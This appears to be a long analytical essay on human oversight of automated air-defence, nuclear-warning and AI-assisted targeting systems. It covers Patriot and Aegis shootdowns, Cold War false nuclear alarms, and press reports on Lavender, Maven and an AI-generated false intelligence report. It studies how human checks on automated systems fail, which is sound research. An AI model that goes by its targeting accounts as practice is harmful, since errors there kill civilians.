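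Everything the battery's crew could see supported firing. The Tornado's IFF had failed, probably because it lost power, and nothing in the cockpit warned the aircrew. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used, although a power failure would presumably have disabled that too. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to fit a jet descending to land, because they covered the many types in use worldwide and not just the known Iraqi threat.

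The missing reply was weaker evidence than it seemed. To use invented numbers, if 1,000 friendly aircraft pass a battery for every anti-radiation missile fired at it, and IFF has failed on one aircraft in 100, the crew will meet ten friendly aircraft that do not reply for every missile. The lack of a reply was also one of the computer's criteria, so it added little to what the crew already knew from the symbol on the screen.

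The inquiry found that if the crew had delayed firing, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew could therefore probably have prevented the shootdown by waiting, without working out what the target was. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. Waiting would also have been dangerous if the target had been a real missile.

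The 2026 proposal's figure of less than ten seconds also appears in Hawley's 2007 report, but the inquiry's figure is more credible because the RAF board had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries. Hawley mentioned the shorter time in passing, in a sentence about ballistic missiles. If the crew had only ten seconds, the accident could show that the window was too short, whereas a minute would show that a longer window may not help people who have no independent information and have learned not to wait.

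### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders apparently wanted another check before Patriot fired. According to Hawley, units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. In effect, a person now had to consent to firing instead of having to veto it.

On 2 April, Patriot reported a false ballistic missile track, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either didn't know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. As the interceptor approached the supposed missile, its seeker found the F/A-18 instead.

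On paper, this arrangement nearly met Article 36's demand for a positive human action to start an attack, because no launcher could fire until a person gave an order. But the same order meant both "get ready" and "fire", and a person can approve an attack by accident when the order that approves it also does something else.

The crew had one more chance to stop the attack by aborting the interceptor in flight. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that there had been enough evidence to do so. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and doubts that the crew knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18.

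The Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, then took away their authority to fire, even in self-defence. Each engagement now needed specific authorisation from an Air Force controller, and a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get it. Patriot units fired no more missiles in that campaign. Luckily, Hawley writes, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at, so nobody learned what harm the restriction would have done.

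The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Weapon Safe prevents automatic launches, as standby did, but requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement, so readying a launcher should no longer count as consent.

The 11 engagements also suggest that different kinds of target could have different rules. Patriot classified ten of the targets as ballistic missiles and was wrong about one of them. It classified the other, the Tornado, as an anti-radiation missile. Eleven engagements are far too few to estimate error rates, but they fit the inquiry's view that the criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad. The Army could have required consent before firing at that class and kept a veto for ballistic missiles, which often leave too little time to ask.

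### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, then head of the Army's air-defence branch, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team traced the accidents mainly to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

Patriot's engineers had adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and the computer is more likely to misclassify what it detects. The Army therefore originally advised against using automatic mode. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army came to rely on that mode, while giving crews less training and assigning less experienced people to them. Tests had shown that Patriot misclassified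 targets, but operator training did not cover this.

Hawley calls the underlying fault "undisciplined automation", in which engineers automate every function they can and leave the rest to operators without checking whether people can do it. Patriot's automatic mode also gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. Hawley concludes that a crew without adequate training turns a supervised system into a fully automated one, whatever its official mode.

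The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had noticed the target, had a failed IFF query on their screen and followed the rules, so Vane's complaint of a "lack of vigilance" doesn't describe them well. A more alert crew with the same screen and training would probably have fired too. In signal detection terms, the actual crew's sensitivity was low because nearly all their evidence came from Patriot, and their training had set the criterion in favour of firing.

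Hawley had warned against automatic mode in a 1992 paper, so he had some interest in finding it at fault. But the Army's own board also criticised crew training for emphasising "rote drills", and the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, wanted operators to have more control over engagements.

### Remedies that remain half-tested

Hawley's team recommended that soldiers rather than the machine make the final decision to fire, and that they have the information and expertise to make it well. The Army no longer considered "two people inside a van" enough to run an engagement, so it tried out a larger command post, similar in concept to the combat information centre on a Navy cruiser. It also began to teach trainees how to question Patriot's classifications.

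Developing expertise was harder. Hawley wanted trainees to practise on difficult, ambiguous cases with expert instructors and then stay in the job for several years. He later added that engineers should test a system with skilled operators while they can still change the design.

There is little sign that these measures have solved the problem. In an operational test of new software and the larger command post, crews still shot down friendly aircraft too often, although they had also been poorly prepared for the test. In 2017 Hawley reported that such incidents continued in tests, especially when events departed from the script. A demonstration of the new training went well, but by 2011 the Army had done little to adopt it. The full set of remedies has therefore never been properly tested.

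Hawley has become less optimistic over the years, and now thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise such a complex system reliably. But he does not want people to approve every shot. In an attack by large numbers of ballistic missiles, operators who supervise too closely could be overwhelmed, so he considers a high level of automation necessary in that case.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

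Patriot gave its crews false information, whereas in 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes misread information that was largely correct. The ship carried Aegis, the Navy's system for tracking aircraft and missiles and guiding interceptors towards them.

On 3 July, the Vincennes opened fire on Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf at 9.43 a.m., according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*. At 9.47, Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300, took off from Iran 27 minutes late. About seven minutes later, missiles from the Vincennes destroyed it, killing all 290 people on board.

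Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Its findings contradicted what Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had first told the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared the two accounts:

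| | First public account | Inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | More than 500 mph | 400 to 475 mph |
| Height | 7,000 to 9,000 feet, diving | 10,000 feet, climbing |
| Route | Outside the usual air corridor | Inside the corridor |

According to Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines*, Aegis had recorded the plane climbing at about 400 mph. But the crew reported a descending military aircraft. The inquiry blamed the stress of combat, which most of the crew were experiencing for the first time that morning. They also had reason to expect an attack, since an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before.

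The crew was under time pressure but had minutes to notice that the aircraft was climbing. Some students in Manzey's experiments also opened the right reading and misremembered it, even though they were not in combat. The accurate data may also have been hard to read. The Pentagon promised to modify the displays that show critical information about approaching targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

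Requiring human consent offered no protection here, because the people who had to consent had made the mistake themselves. A software check on the crew might have helped, by comparing their report of a descent with the recorded altitudes and warning them of the contradiction before they fired. But the accident doesn't show that Aegis would not have fired on the airliner in automatic mode, since that mode fires at whatever meets the criteria it has been given.

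### The Army's practice and the Navy's

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses these accidents to compare the Army and the Navy. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis have nearly the same range of settings, from manual identification to automatic fire that a person can halt. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On Aegis ships, several qualified sailors help identify a target, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. Navy training material also warns that equipment can fail.

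The three CSET researchers conclude that an organisation's rules, staffing and training can make automation bias more or less likely, and that neither service's approach removes the risk. The first conclusion is plausible, but two services with different missions and a handful of accidents can't show how large the effect is. The services also differ less than they seem to. A Navy crew following its 1991 manual could have shot down the Tornado too, because the manual warns about faulty IFF but also tells crews to treat a contact as an enemy if time is short and it doesn't send the correct reply.

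A more recent accident makes the Navy's practice look even less protective. Shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the Navy's investigation. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile reached it. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target.

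The ship's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles like those Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing. As with the Tornado, IFF was faulty and the people relying on it didn't know. The data link that shares aircraft positions had been down for about three hours that evening, and people on the Gettysburg thought all friendly aircraft had landed. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the Navy later found the IFF problem on other ships too, and spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults.

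The investigation still found that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given the information available. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of "forceful backup" among the causes, which suggests that colleagues did not challenge the mistake firmly enough. Having several qualified people present therefore doesn't guarantee several independent checks, just as having a second pilot didn't in Skitka's experiment.

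A correct objection can fail to reach the person firing. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, and according to TWZ, people on the ship ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The battle watch captain did not give the order to hold fire until almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The Gettysburg fired both missiles within about a minute or two, so an immediate order might have prevented the second launch, but this one came too late.

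In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) examined four air-defence systems involved in shootdowns and drew out three conditions for meaningful control. Operators must understand how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses. They must also understand the situation around them, and be able to scrutinise the machine's decisions instead of trusting them too readily. Bode and Watts want international law to require all three conditions, and argue that human control is essentially meaningless without them.

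The crew that shot down the Tornado met none of the conditions. The Vincennes crew had accurate data but misunderstood the situation, so supplying accurate information is not enough to meet the second condition. The conditions describe these failures well, but the cases were chosen because the crews failed, so they can't show how often crews who meet the conditions succeed.

### What inquiries leave out

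The US lost three F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026, in what US Central Command called apparent friendly fire by Kuwaiti air defences. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) presented the loss as a warning about AI, but also noted conflicting accounts of whether a Patriot or a Kuwaiti fighter jet had fired. No published finding shows what part automation played, so the incident doesn't yet add evidence about human oversight.

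Even in a thorough inquiry, investigators already know that a mistake was made and which clue mattered, whereas the crew had to pick that clue out from everything else on their screens. The claim that Patriot would have reclassified the Tornado is also a judgement about something that never happened, although the change in the jet's flight path makes it reasonable.

The largest gap is the absence of successful vetoes, because a crew that holds fire on a friendly aircraft seldom prompts an inquiry. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with Patriot's automatic mode in 1991 but gives no count, and without one nobody can calculate how often crews stopped wrong engagements. If Patriot proposed 20 wrong engagements in 2003 and crews stopped 18, their hit rate was 90%, but it was zero if Patriot proposed only the two that became accidents. The inquiries into the Tornado and F/A-18 shootdowns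 are compatible with either figure.

The Gettysburg investigation found that the ship had also targeted a third F/A-18 but had not fired at it. This may have been a successful veto, or the crew may only have been lucky. The reason could be as instructive as the two launches in showing what makes a crew stop in time, but Marine Corps Times does not give it, and the Navy redacted many of the investigation's conclusions.

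## Historical records of false nuclear alarms

Almost all the recorded nuclear false alarms are successes, the kind of case that air-defence inquiries leave out. In each one, a sensor or computer reported a missile attack that wasn't happening, people had minutes to judge the report, and nobody launched a weapon.

Around 1980, American warnings of missile attack passed through the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD). Satellites detected the heat of missile engines, and radars tracked objects in flight. NORAD's computers analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts, including the Pentagon's and that of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Hart and Goldwater (1980) told the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that the satellites and the main radar for detecting submarine-launched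 missiles also sent their data directly to all four posts. Duty officers could therefore compare NORAD's display with data straight from the sensors.

When something looked suspicious, the duty officers held a conference call. A second-level call brought in senior commanders, and a third-level call would have brought in the president. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 147 first-level calls about possible threats to North America and four second-level calls. Nobody had ever held a third-level call. This was management by consent, because launching nuclear weapons required an order from the top.

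### Test data on a live display

On 9 November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack fed its data into NORAD's live warning display. The display showed what looked exactly like an all-out attack, according to *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015).

Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the false alarm of November 9, 1979 to President Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed anomalies that a real attack could not have produced. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and had detected none. Brown wrote that officers judged the alarm false in less than six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes.

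Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that missile crews received preliminary launch warnings and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown had better access to the records, but he also had a reason to reassure the president.

The most famous story about these alarms comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former White House aide, quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Colonel William Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that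 other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive dates the 3 a.m. calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates them to 3 June 1980. The hour fits the June alarm, which began just before 2.30 a.m. in Washington, but Gates blamed a misplaced exercise tape, which fits the November alarm. Gates heard the story second-hand and may have merged two events.

### A faulty chip

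NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them attack messages with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980 a 46-cent chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos.

Pavel Podvig, a researcher on Russian nuclear forces, reconstructed the timeline in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). At 2.25 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Two minutes after the first warning, SAC ordered its bomber and tanker crews to start their engines. NORAD then reported that no sensor had detected a launch, the display cleared, and the crews shut the engines down. At 2.31 the display showed 2,020 land-based missiles, and at 2.37 the Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine-launched missiles.

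Officers at every post concluded within minutes that the data were false. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons: the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and officers at different posts were seeing different attacks. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, says that recognising the error took two to three minutes.

Even so, the alarm lasted 32 minutes. At 2.49 the Pentagon's duty officer raised the call to the second level, which Podvig finds hard to explain, since everyone already disbelieved the data. According to Hart and Goldwater, the officer wanted to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. But a second-level call set off its own procedures, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off two minutes later. The president's airborne command post had taxied into position earlier that night. A fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980)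 forwarded to Brown says a senior watch officer ordered it to stay where it was.

Those two aircraft come closest in these records to a test of a veto, because under standing procedures both would take off unless somebody intervened. An officer stopped one, but the other took off even though NORAD had already assessed the warning as false. The flight did no harm, but it shows that the actions an alarm triggers may continue even when people agree that the alarm is false.

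On 6 June the fault recurred while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Podvig notes that SAC kept its alert going for 13 minutes after the conference call ended. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, lists a second-level call for that day too, in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). That is probably a mistake, because the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same afternoon, says the alarm stayed below that level.

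GAO considered the 1979 and 1980 failures preventable and blamed faulty procedures and too few checks on outgoing messages. NORAD had been unable to see the messages it was sending to the other posts, so it added a display for them. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

Senators Hart and Goldwater denied that the alarms had brought the United States close to nuclear war, but GAO later testified that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The documents support the senators about launching weapons, since the alarms never reached the level of call that included the president, but they support GAO about the bombers. SAC put them on alert twice in four days because of a display that its own sensor data contradicted.

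### Petrov's five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker near Moscow that checked warnings from Soviet satellites. The system reported a missile launch in the United States, then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think that high clouds above a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight into a satellite's sensors. Soviet radars gave about 15 minutes' warning of an attack. The satellites, which had entered service that year, were meant to extend this to about 30 minutes.

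Petrov decided that the alarm was false, mainly because he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles. Physics Today adds that he distrusted the satellites and that ground radar showed nothing unusual. The radar was weak evidence at first, because it couldn't have detected missiles until they rose above the horizon, roughly 15 minutes into a half-hour flight. Petrov also spoke of "a funny feeling in my gut", according to RFE/RL.

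The political situation in 1983 gave Petrov little reason for calm. Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior officials feared a Western first strike that year, though to varying degrees. Petrov therefore judged the alarm false less because he thought an attack was unlikely than because he expected a real one to look different.

Forden and colleagues think the warning Petrov received may have gone to the General Staff automatically, because he recalled officers there ringing him for more information. That would contradict the popular story that he prevented a nuclear war by keeping the warning from his superiors. They write that he took no action, but in other accounts he told his superiors that the alarm was false.

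A confirmed alarm would probably not have led to a launch either. Several levels of command stood above Petrov, and Soviet plans at the time seem to have called for retaliation only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If so, a warning could at most have produced a preliminary order to prepare the forces. Forden and colleagues, however, call the launch arrangements unclear. Had Petrov confirmed the attack, someone more senior would probably have had to recognise the alarm as false, with less time and against the duty officer's report. That would have been more dangerous, but it would not have made war automatic.

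Petrov gained little from being right. RFE/RL reports that his superiors praised him at first but later reprimanded him over paperwork, and Petrov believed that investigators wanted a scapegoat for the satellites' flaws.

### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, scientists in Norway launched a large research rocket to study the northern lights. It looked to Russian radar operators like a missile fired from a submarine in the Norwegian Sea. Such a missile might have left Russia about ten minutes to react. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The warning went up to President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Officers tracking the rocket saw within minutes that it was not heading for Russia.

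Accounts of the danger differ here too. Some writers treat the open briefcase as evidence that Russia nearly launched its missiles, while others suspect that Yeltsin dramatised a routine step. The case rests mostly on officials' statements and later interviews, so it is weaker evidence than the American cases. Relations with the West were much better than in 1983, which presumably made a surprise attack harder to believe. Even if nobody had judged the rocket harmless, a missile launch would have needed an order from Yeltsin.

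### Where the contradicting evidence came from

| Alarm | Main evidence against it | When it was available |
|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Satellites and radars detected no attack | Within a minute |
| June 1980 | Sensors detected nothing, and the displays disagreed | Within 2 to 3 minutes |
| September 1983 | Only five missiles | At once, though radar could not confirm it for many minutes |
| January 1995 | The rocket's path led away from Russia | After several minutes |

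In the two American cases the error arose downstream of the sensors, so a direct line to the sensors was enough to expose it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no direct line to a second source. A direct line to the satellite would not have helped Petrov, because the satellite itself was wrong. Only an instrument that worked differently, such as radar, or one that looked from another angle could have shown whether the alarm was real. The Soviet Union apparently added a satellite with a different view the following year.

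A second source of warning can also mislead. On 14 March 1980, American sensors detected real missiles that Soviet forces had launched as an exercise. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that one missile's possible paths included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Five minutes after the call began, officers knew that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east. If the chip had failed during those five minutes, the sensors would have seemed to confirm the false display. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, raises the same possibility and adds that officers might have been jumpier during a crisis.

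### From consent to veto

In all four cases, nothing would launch unless a person acted. An officer who was unsure could wait for radar data, ring another command post or ask for a second opinion. Under a veto rule, the launch would have gone ahead unless the same officer became sure enough to stop it before time ran out.

Suppose that in November 1979 the missiles would have launched after five minutes unless someone objected. Officers had strong doubts after one minute, but they took nearly six minutes to reach a formal conclusion by Brown's account and eight by the other. The outcome would have depended on whether someone with the authority to object was willing to act on doubts alone. The alarms show that trained people with independent sensors can recognise a false warning within minutes, which supports one part of the case for a veto. They provide much less evidence that people would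 object in time, and the 32 minutes it took to end the June alarm are discouraging.

Podvig concludes that keeping a human in the loop guarantees little. In June 1980 the operators could see sensor data showing no attack, yet they kept following checklists triggered by random numbers. His conclusion seems right about the alerts, but the same operators had no difficulty holding back from the one step that couldn't be reversed.

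### Would disbelief always have worked?

A person who dismissed every nuclear alarm without looking at it would also have passed all four tests. Their hit rate would be perfect and their false veto rate 100%, but nobody could measure the second figure because no real attack has ever occurred. The alarms therefore can't show how well the officers would have told a false warning from a true one.

Some evidence suggests that the officers weren't simply disbelieving every warning. They escalated only a few of the 147 possible threats, and in March 1980 they took real launches seriously until they knew where the missiles would land. Other evidence points the other way. On 3 October 1979, a radar reported with high confidence that a submarine-launched missile would land off the coast of Oregon. According to Odom's *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), the rules required the duty officer to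 make a call that included Brown and Brzezinski, but the officers held back. They were right, since the object was part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. But the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that Odom, who was on a lower-level call, told Brzezinski it had made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". After the November alarm, the State Department adviser Marshal Shulman complained of complacency about false alerts.

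Survivorship bias also distorts the record, because if somebody had believed a false alarm and started a nuclear war, few records or historians might have survived. Even without that bias, zero mistaken launches in 147 possible threats is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2%. Most of those threats were probably easy to dismiss, so the rate for convincing alarms could be higher. The count also omits errors by computers and communications equipment, which NORAD did not record before June 1980.

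Petrov's reasoning could have failed in a real war. An attacker might begin with a few submarine-launched missiles aimed at command posts and radars, and an officer who expected hundreds would dismiss them. Hart and Goldwater worried about a related case, in which faulty data arrived just before a real attack and left command post crews searching for a fault.

The usual reply is that a false launch does far more harm than a delayed one. If it does 100 times as much, the ideal supervisor again vetoes a launch when the chance of error is above about 1%. With so many false alarms and no real attack on record, a warning would need very strong confirmation to bring the chance of error below that level. A strong bias towards disbelief is then sound policy, even though it would sometimes be wrong.

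The reply assumes that a country can still retaliate after waiting. In June 1980, in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, Odom urged the White House to build a command system that could survive a large attack, so that the president could respond at a time of American choosing instead of within the five or ten minutes that NORAD provided. He doubted that the country's leaders would survive a strike on the existing system. As long as waiting might mean losing the ability to respond, commanders had a reason to keep the option of launching quickly, and the officers judging an alarm had less time to find out that it was false.

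## Press reports and testimony on AI-assisted targeting

In recent wars, officers who approve targets proposed by software may see little beyond the software's conclusion, whereas the officers who judged the nuclear alarms could compare a warning with the sensors behind it. Governments have since released many of the records of those alarms, but most records of the targeting work are secret. The public knows about that work mainly from journalists and their unnamed sources, some of whom describe human approval as a rubber stamp.

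These officers work under management by consent, but their experience is still relevant to veto windows, because someone who approves a wrong target after a brief look would presumably not have vetoed it either.

### Twenty seconds for each name

The best-known account is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), published by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. It draws on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war in Gaza and worked with AI that generated targets. They described a system called Lavender, which marked suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential bombing targets. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people.

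The officers said the army let them adopt Lavender's lists without checking why the machine had selected each person or examining the raw intelligence. One officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. The officers also said about 10% of the names were wrong, based on the army's own check of several hundred.

A man whom Lavender had wrongly marked as a militant would always pass that check. If the account is accurate, the officer caught none of these errors and would not have caught any by looking at the same screen for longer.

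If a reviewer knows nothing about a name except the 10% error rate, the threshold for an ideal supervisor implies that approval makes sense only if killing a wrongly marked person does less than nine times as much harm as sparing a real militant. This calculation leaves out the relatives and neighbours whom a strike on a home may kill, whether or not the target was marked correctly.

The size of the list probably did not force anyone to work so fast, either. Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and about 6,200 hours at ten minutes each, which is a month's work for 26 people. The army may have been short of trained analysts, and ten minutes might still have been too little, but the time limit apparently came from the demand for targets rather than from an incoming missile.

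The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputed the account in a statement that the Guardian published. They denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is a militant. They described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said their rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

Both sides therefore agree that the army had a tool that compiled information on suspected militants. They disagree about what its output meant and how carefully people checked it. A rule requiring independent examination doesn't show that officers followed it. +972 Magazine shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian, according to Fortune (2024), so the two outlets relied on the same six people and don't independently confirm each other. Nobody has published how many names reviewers rejected or whether 20 seconds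 was typical, and no public inquiry with access to the army's records appears to have tested either version.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that American forces relied on the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir, to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals. According to Air Force Times, it also used Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike. Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) that language models raised the number of targets Maven could process each day from about 1,000 to 5,000.

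American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign in Iran. By the eleventh day they had made 5,500 strikes, according to *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that AI did in seconds work that used to take hours or days, but that a human always made the final decision.

A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but that doesn't tell us how long each target was reviewed. Many people can review targets at once, and planners had probably prepared much of the first day's list before the war. A team of 125 people working an eight-hour shift could give each target an hour of one person's attention. The pace is therefore compatible with either careful review or almost none. Cooper's assurance that humans make the final decision doesn't settle the matter, because that would be true even if an officer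 looked at a name for only 20 seconds.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. President Trump has said he has seen nothing to convince him that the missile was American. But according to Klare, US officials told the New York Times that a military investigation had found the United States responsible.

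American intelligence had listed the school's site as a naval facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to Bloomberg's sources, cited in RT's *Probe Reveals Reason for US Bombing of Iranian Girls School* (2026), an analyst noticed in 2019 that it was a school but recorded this in a digital tool not connected to the official database used to prepare strikes. If so, the correction existed for more than six years without reaching the people who chose the targets.

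Sources disagree about how much AI contributed to the strike. Those in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people for overlooking subtle changes in satellite images and for either missing public information about the school or failing to add it to the database. An internet search might have identified the school, since Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. In September, Bloomberg reported that an unreleased Pentagon review had listed overreliance on AI as a contributing cause, alongside flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays this report, but its headline overstates the finding.

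The two explanations are compatible. People let the record go out of date, and a process that turned records into strike plans very quickly may have left them fewer chances to notice the error. But no published evidence shows what Maven recommended for this site, or whether anyone rechecked the target before the attack.

A reviewer who relied on the official database would have seen a naval facility, no matter how long they looked. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led the Pentagon's work on Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. The shortage of skilled reviewers predates the language models. According to The Decoder, Shanahan also called targeting a moribund career field and said he could barely find people for it as early as 2017.

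According to Keating (2026), *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, Palantir changed Maven after the strike so that it re-examines the underlying intelligence before recommending a target. This check could catch an old record, but it would not have found the analyst's 2019 note unless someone had also connected the databases.

Cooper's investigation finished in April, according to Bloomberg's sources, but the Pentagon did not publish it. In July, members of Congress demanded its release (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), and CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed a review of the intelligence behind the strike. By early December there was also a lawsuit, according to Iranian state media (Press TV, 2026, *Minab school massacre lawsuit sparks call for justice*). The findings apparently remained secret.

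### The ship that nobody boarded

In the spring of 2026, during the same war, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Shortly before the operation, officials discovered that the finding was false. CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported the incident in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

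Four people familiar with the episode described the plans to CNN. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air, according to Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Other outlets repeated the story, but they all relied on CNN, so their articles don't independently confirm it. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

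Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) summarises how the error spread. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest to a chatbot, which combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the result into the standard intelligence report format, and circulated it. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, and CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying.

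The second step may have done as much damage as the first. An experienced reader might have been suspicious of a chatbot's answer, but this looked like an ordinary report, and officials evidently learned only by investigating that AI had helped to write it. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers failed to question their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of where the information came from.

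CNN's sources say that officials "dug deeper" into the report just before the operation, but not who did so, what prompted them, or how long it took. If a routine check caught the error, the episode is evidence that review works even late in an operation. If someone caught it by chance, the next false report might get through. Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information, which makes a routine check somewhat less likely.

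The time available and the obvious stakes probably helped in this case. Assembling aircraft and a boarding party takes time, and seizing a Chinese ship could clearly start a war, so there was an obvious reason to check the report again. There is no such obvious reason to recheck a school that is listed as a naval facility among 1,000 targets.

The officials also came closer to exercising a veto than the Israeli officers did, because the aircraft were flying and the operation would presumably have continued if nobody had intervened. They succeeded because they could check what the report's conclusion was based on while there was still time to call off the boarding.

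### Volume under a veto rule

If the army in Abraham's account had used a 20-second veto window instead of requiring approval, officers who checked only that a target was male would have let through the same misidentified targets, along with any that came up while they were busy.

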